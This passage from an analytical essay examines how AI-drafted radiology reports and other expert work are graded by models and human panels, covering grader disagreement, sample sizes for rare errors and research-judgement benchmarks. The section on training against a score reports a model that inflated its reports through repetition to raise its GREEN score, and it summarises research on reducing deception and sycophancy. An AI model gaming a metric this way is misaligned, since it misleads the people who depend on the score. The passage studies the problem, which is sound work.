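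Claims that an AI matches experts are open to a similar doubt. According to Elangovan and colleagues, earlier studies reported expert-level performance on the CheXpert dataset because a model had an F1 of 0.60 and radiologists had 0.62. But good and poor readers will get more similar scores the more films a test includes on which experts are evenly split.

### A judge can learn a group's habits

Radiologists' reports reflect both what they saw and how their department writes. A language-model judge trained on those reports, or on one panel's ratings, improves its score by predicting both. The judge that Bologna and colleagues trained on one group's ratings did much worse on another group's error counts, though the change of task may explain part of the drop.

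Research on academic publishing raises the same question. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained language models on journals' publication decisions. The trained models judged short descriptions of management research better than human experts did, while 11 frontier models without this training barely beat chance. The trained models may have learned to recognise good research, what management journals tend to publish, or both. A test based on the same journals' standards could not distinguish between these possibilities.

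The habits are defensible because they often reflect knowledge. A radiologist in intensive care who leaves an enlarged heart out of a report is making a sound judgement about what matters for that patient. A hospital may also want a judge that enforces its own conventions. But researchers cannot use a judge that has learned those conventions to assess whether they are good. If the drafting model learned from the same reports, the judge will tend to approve the omissions that the drafting model is most likely to make. Researchers can look for this by testing the judge against experts from another institution, on the same images, and checking whether its errors follow the first group's conventions.

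### Experts can agree on an error but not on its importance

Finding an error and deciding whether it matters require different information. A radiologist can usually see that a draft says "right" where the reference says "left". To judge whether the mistake would harm the patient, the radiologist must consider what the treating doctor already knows and would do next, and decide how much weight to give an unlikely but serious outcome. In MetricEval-BodyCT, radiologists agreed much more closely on the total number of errors than on the number of significant errors.

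This is a particular problem for critique. Even if a critic pointed out every flaw in a draft, with no false alarms, two radiologists could read the same list and still disagree about whether the draft was safe to send.

Better instructions might resolve much of this disagreement, since RadPref's radiologists, who had labels such as "urgent" and "actionable" to guide them, agreed fairly well on significant errors. Clear definitions are the first thing to try, but making graders consistent doesn't show that the threshold for significance is in the right place. If graders are told to treat a missed 5 mm lung nodule as insignificant, they can all follow that rule perfectly, even though a few patients with such nodules will have cancer. It seems better to record each error once and keep every grader's opinion of its importance, so later users can see how much the result depends on the threshold.

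### Training on a score rewards what the score overlooks

Every practical score leaves something out. If a model can raise its score by getting worse in a way the score doesn't measure, training will tend to make it worse in that way. When researchers trained CheXagent to score higher on GREEN, its reports more than doubled in length, mostly through repetition.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides good evidence on the other side. In this study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents repeatedly trained a small model and tried to improve its scores on public safety benchmarks. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in long simulated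 conversations that probed for bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

So optimising a score can produce real improvements. But Chen and colleagues knew this only because they had further tests that were not used in training, and they chose faults that benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with tasks that depend on flawed human judgement, where an AI researcher's errors may go unnoticed. For radiology reports, the equivalent test would be a new panel of radiologists who see the images. If that panel shares the blind spots of the radiologists who wrote the reference reports, it too will miss what the training has made worse.

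### Rare errors need thousands of reports

A score can also overlook an error because the error is too rare to show up in the test. Suppose an AI system makes a critical error in 1% of reports and another does so in 0.5%. To tell them apart with a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the number of reports needed for each system is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

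Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power, respectively. With error rates of 0.01 and 0.005, n is about 4,700, whereas most of the reader studies described earlier used a few hundred.

The more dangerous system can then score better on average over a few hundred reports. Suppose A, the system with the 1% critical error rate, averages 1.0 minor errors per report, and B, the other system, averages 1.2. Over 100,000 reports, A makes 20,000 fewer minor errors but 500 more critical ones, so B is better if one critical error counts for more than 40 minor ones.

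In a test on 500 reports from each system, A would make about 500 minor errors and B about 600. If errors occur independently, that difference would be statistically significant about 85% of the time. A would also make about five critical errors and B two or three, but in nearly one such test in four, A would make no more critical errors than B. A developer who looked only at statistically significant differences would usually choose A.

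Disagreement between graders increases the number of reports needed. If graders wrongly see a critical error in 1% of the reports that have none, the number rises from about 4,700 to about 11,000 per system. If they instead miss half of the real critical errors, it rises to about 9,400. The 1% rate is plausible, because when senior radiologists re-examined MAIRA-X's reports, they overturned an earlier reviewer's findings of critical errors in about 1.6% of them.

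Researchers can reduce the number of films needed by selecting ones that show something dangerous. If one film in ten does, and all the critical errors occurred on those films, the error rates on them would be 10% and 5%, and about 430 per system would be enough. This would be a good test for missed emergencies, but false alarms on normal films would need a separate test.

### Medical answers, professional work and research proposals

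Some of the same problems arise in other kinds of long expert work. For HealthBench (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging AI answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion carries points that weight it by severity, and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets it. Where several physicians had also judged whether answers met the criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with them more closely than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas.

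In GDPval (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare pieces of work, such as legal briefs and spreadsheets, without telling them whether a person or an AI had produced each one. The professionals agreed with one another about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them about 66% of the time.

As with the better radiology metrics, both results show that a model can stand in fairly well for one more expert. HealthBench is the closer match because physicians had already divided a good answer into separate points. As in radiology, agreement doesn't show that the physicians chose the right points or weighted them correctly.

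AI safety research proposals are harder to judge. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with two pairs of researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers spent about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

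Baig and colleagues raised this figure to 68% by keeping only preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, which left 65 of 353 comparisons. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, labelled by researchers who were strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, based on simulated comparisons in which the two proposals' scores could come from different people. Agreement was 83% where one other researcher had scored both proposals, but that covers only 50 of the pairs.

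The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most of the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The models' low scores have several possible explanations. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, which is plainly a fault. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs written for different questions, so it must have done much worse on pairs written for the same question.

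The researchers might also be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model with better judgement than these ten people would lose points where it disagreed with them. Six minutes is not long to assess a research plan, and the researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field.

Some of the problems with radiology judges reappear in *TASTE*. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The recorded discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from how the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance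 of success. These last two kinds resemble radiologists' disagreements over whether an error matters, and a second careful reading would not remove them.

Models do much better when a benchmark can show whether they succeeded. The agents that Chen and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers at reducing measurable faults, but on *TASTE* the same model did no better than chance. Developing a training method and judging a proposal both call for research judgement, so the gap may come partly from how researchers measured success. The tasks also differ in that the agents could try a method, see the result and try again.

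### Why radiology may be a poor guide

Lessons from radiology may not generalise, because its reports are unusually easy to check. A later scan, a biopsy or the patient's recovery sometimes shows who was right. Radiologists have to qualify before they practise, and professional bodies publish guidance on what a report should contain and which findings are urgent, so radiologists at least have a shared standard to argue about. A report also consists of many short claims, most of which a grader can check one at a time.

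A research proposal has few of these advantages. Its value depends on how the parts fit together, so a plan of sensible steps can still waste a year. Proposals could be tested by carrying them out, but people mostly carry out the ones they already like. Outcomes would therefore be available only for a biased sample, much as CT scans are available only for patients whose doctors ordered one. When a project failed, it would also be unclear whether the idea was bad or was carried out badly.

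This argument is a strong reason not to copy radiology's remedies, because severity tiers and counts of matched findings only work when the output can be split into separate claims, and there may be no sensible way to split a legal strategy or a safety argument. It is a weaker reason to dismiss radiology's warnings. If a single reference, a shared habit or a rare serious error can mislead graders who have images, guidelines and occasional biopsies, graders who have none of these are unlikely to do better.

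Some of the difficulties, however, are specific to radiology. Doctors wrote the reference reports for patient care, not as answer keys, and often had earlier images that the AI never received. Researchers in other fields can commission several independent answers from the start and give the experts and the AI the same material. In programming and much of mathematics, they can also run tests or check proofs by computer, which makes expert disagreement far less important. The comparison with radiology is most useful for work that can't be checked mechanically and whose outcome won't be known soon, such as deciding whether a safety evaluation included the right questions.
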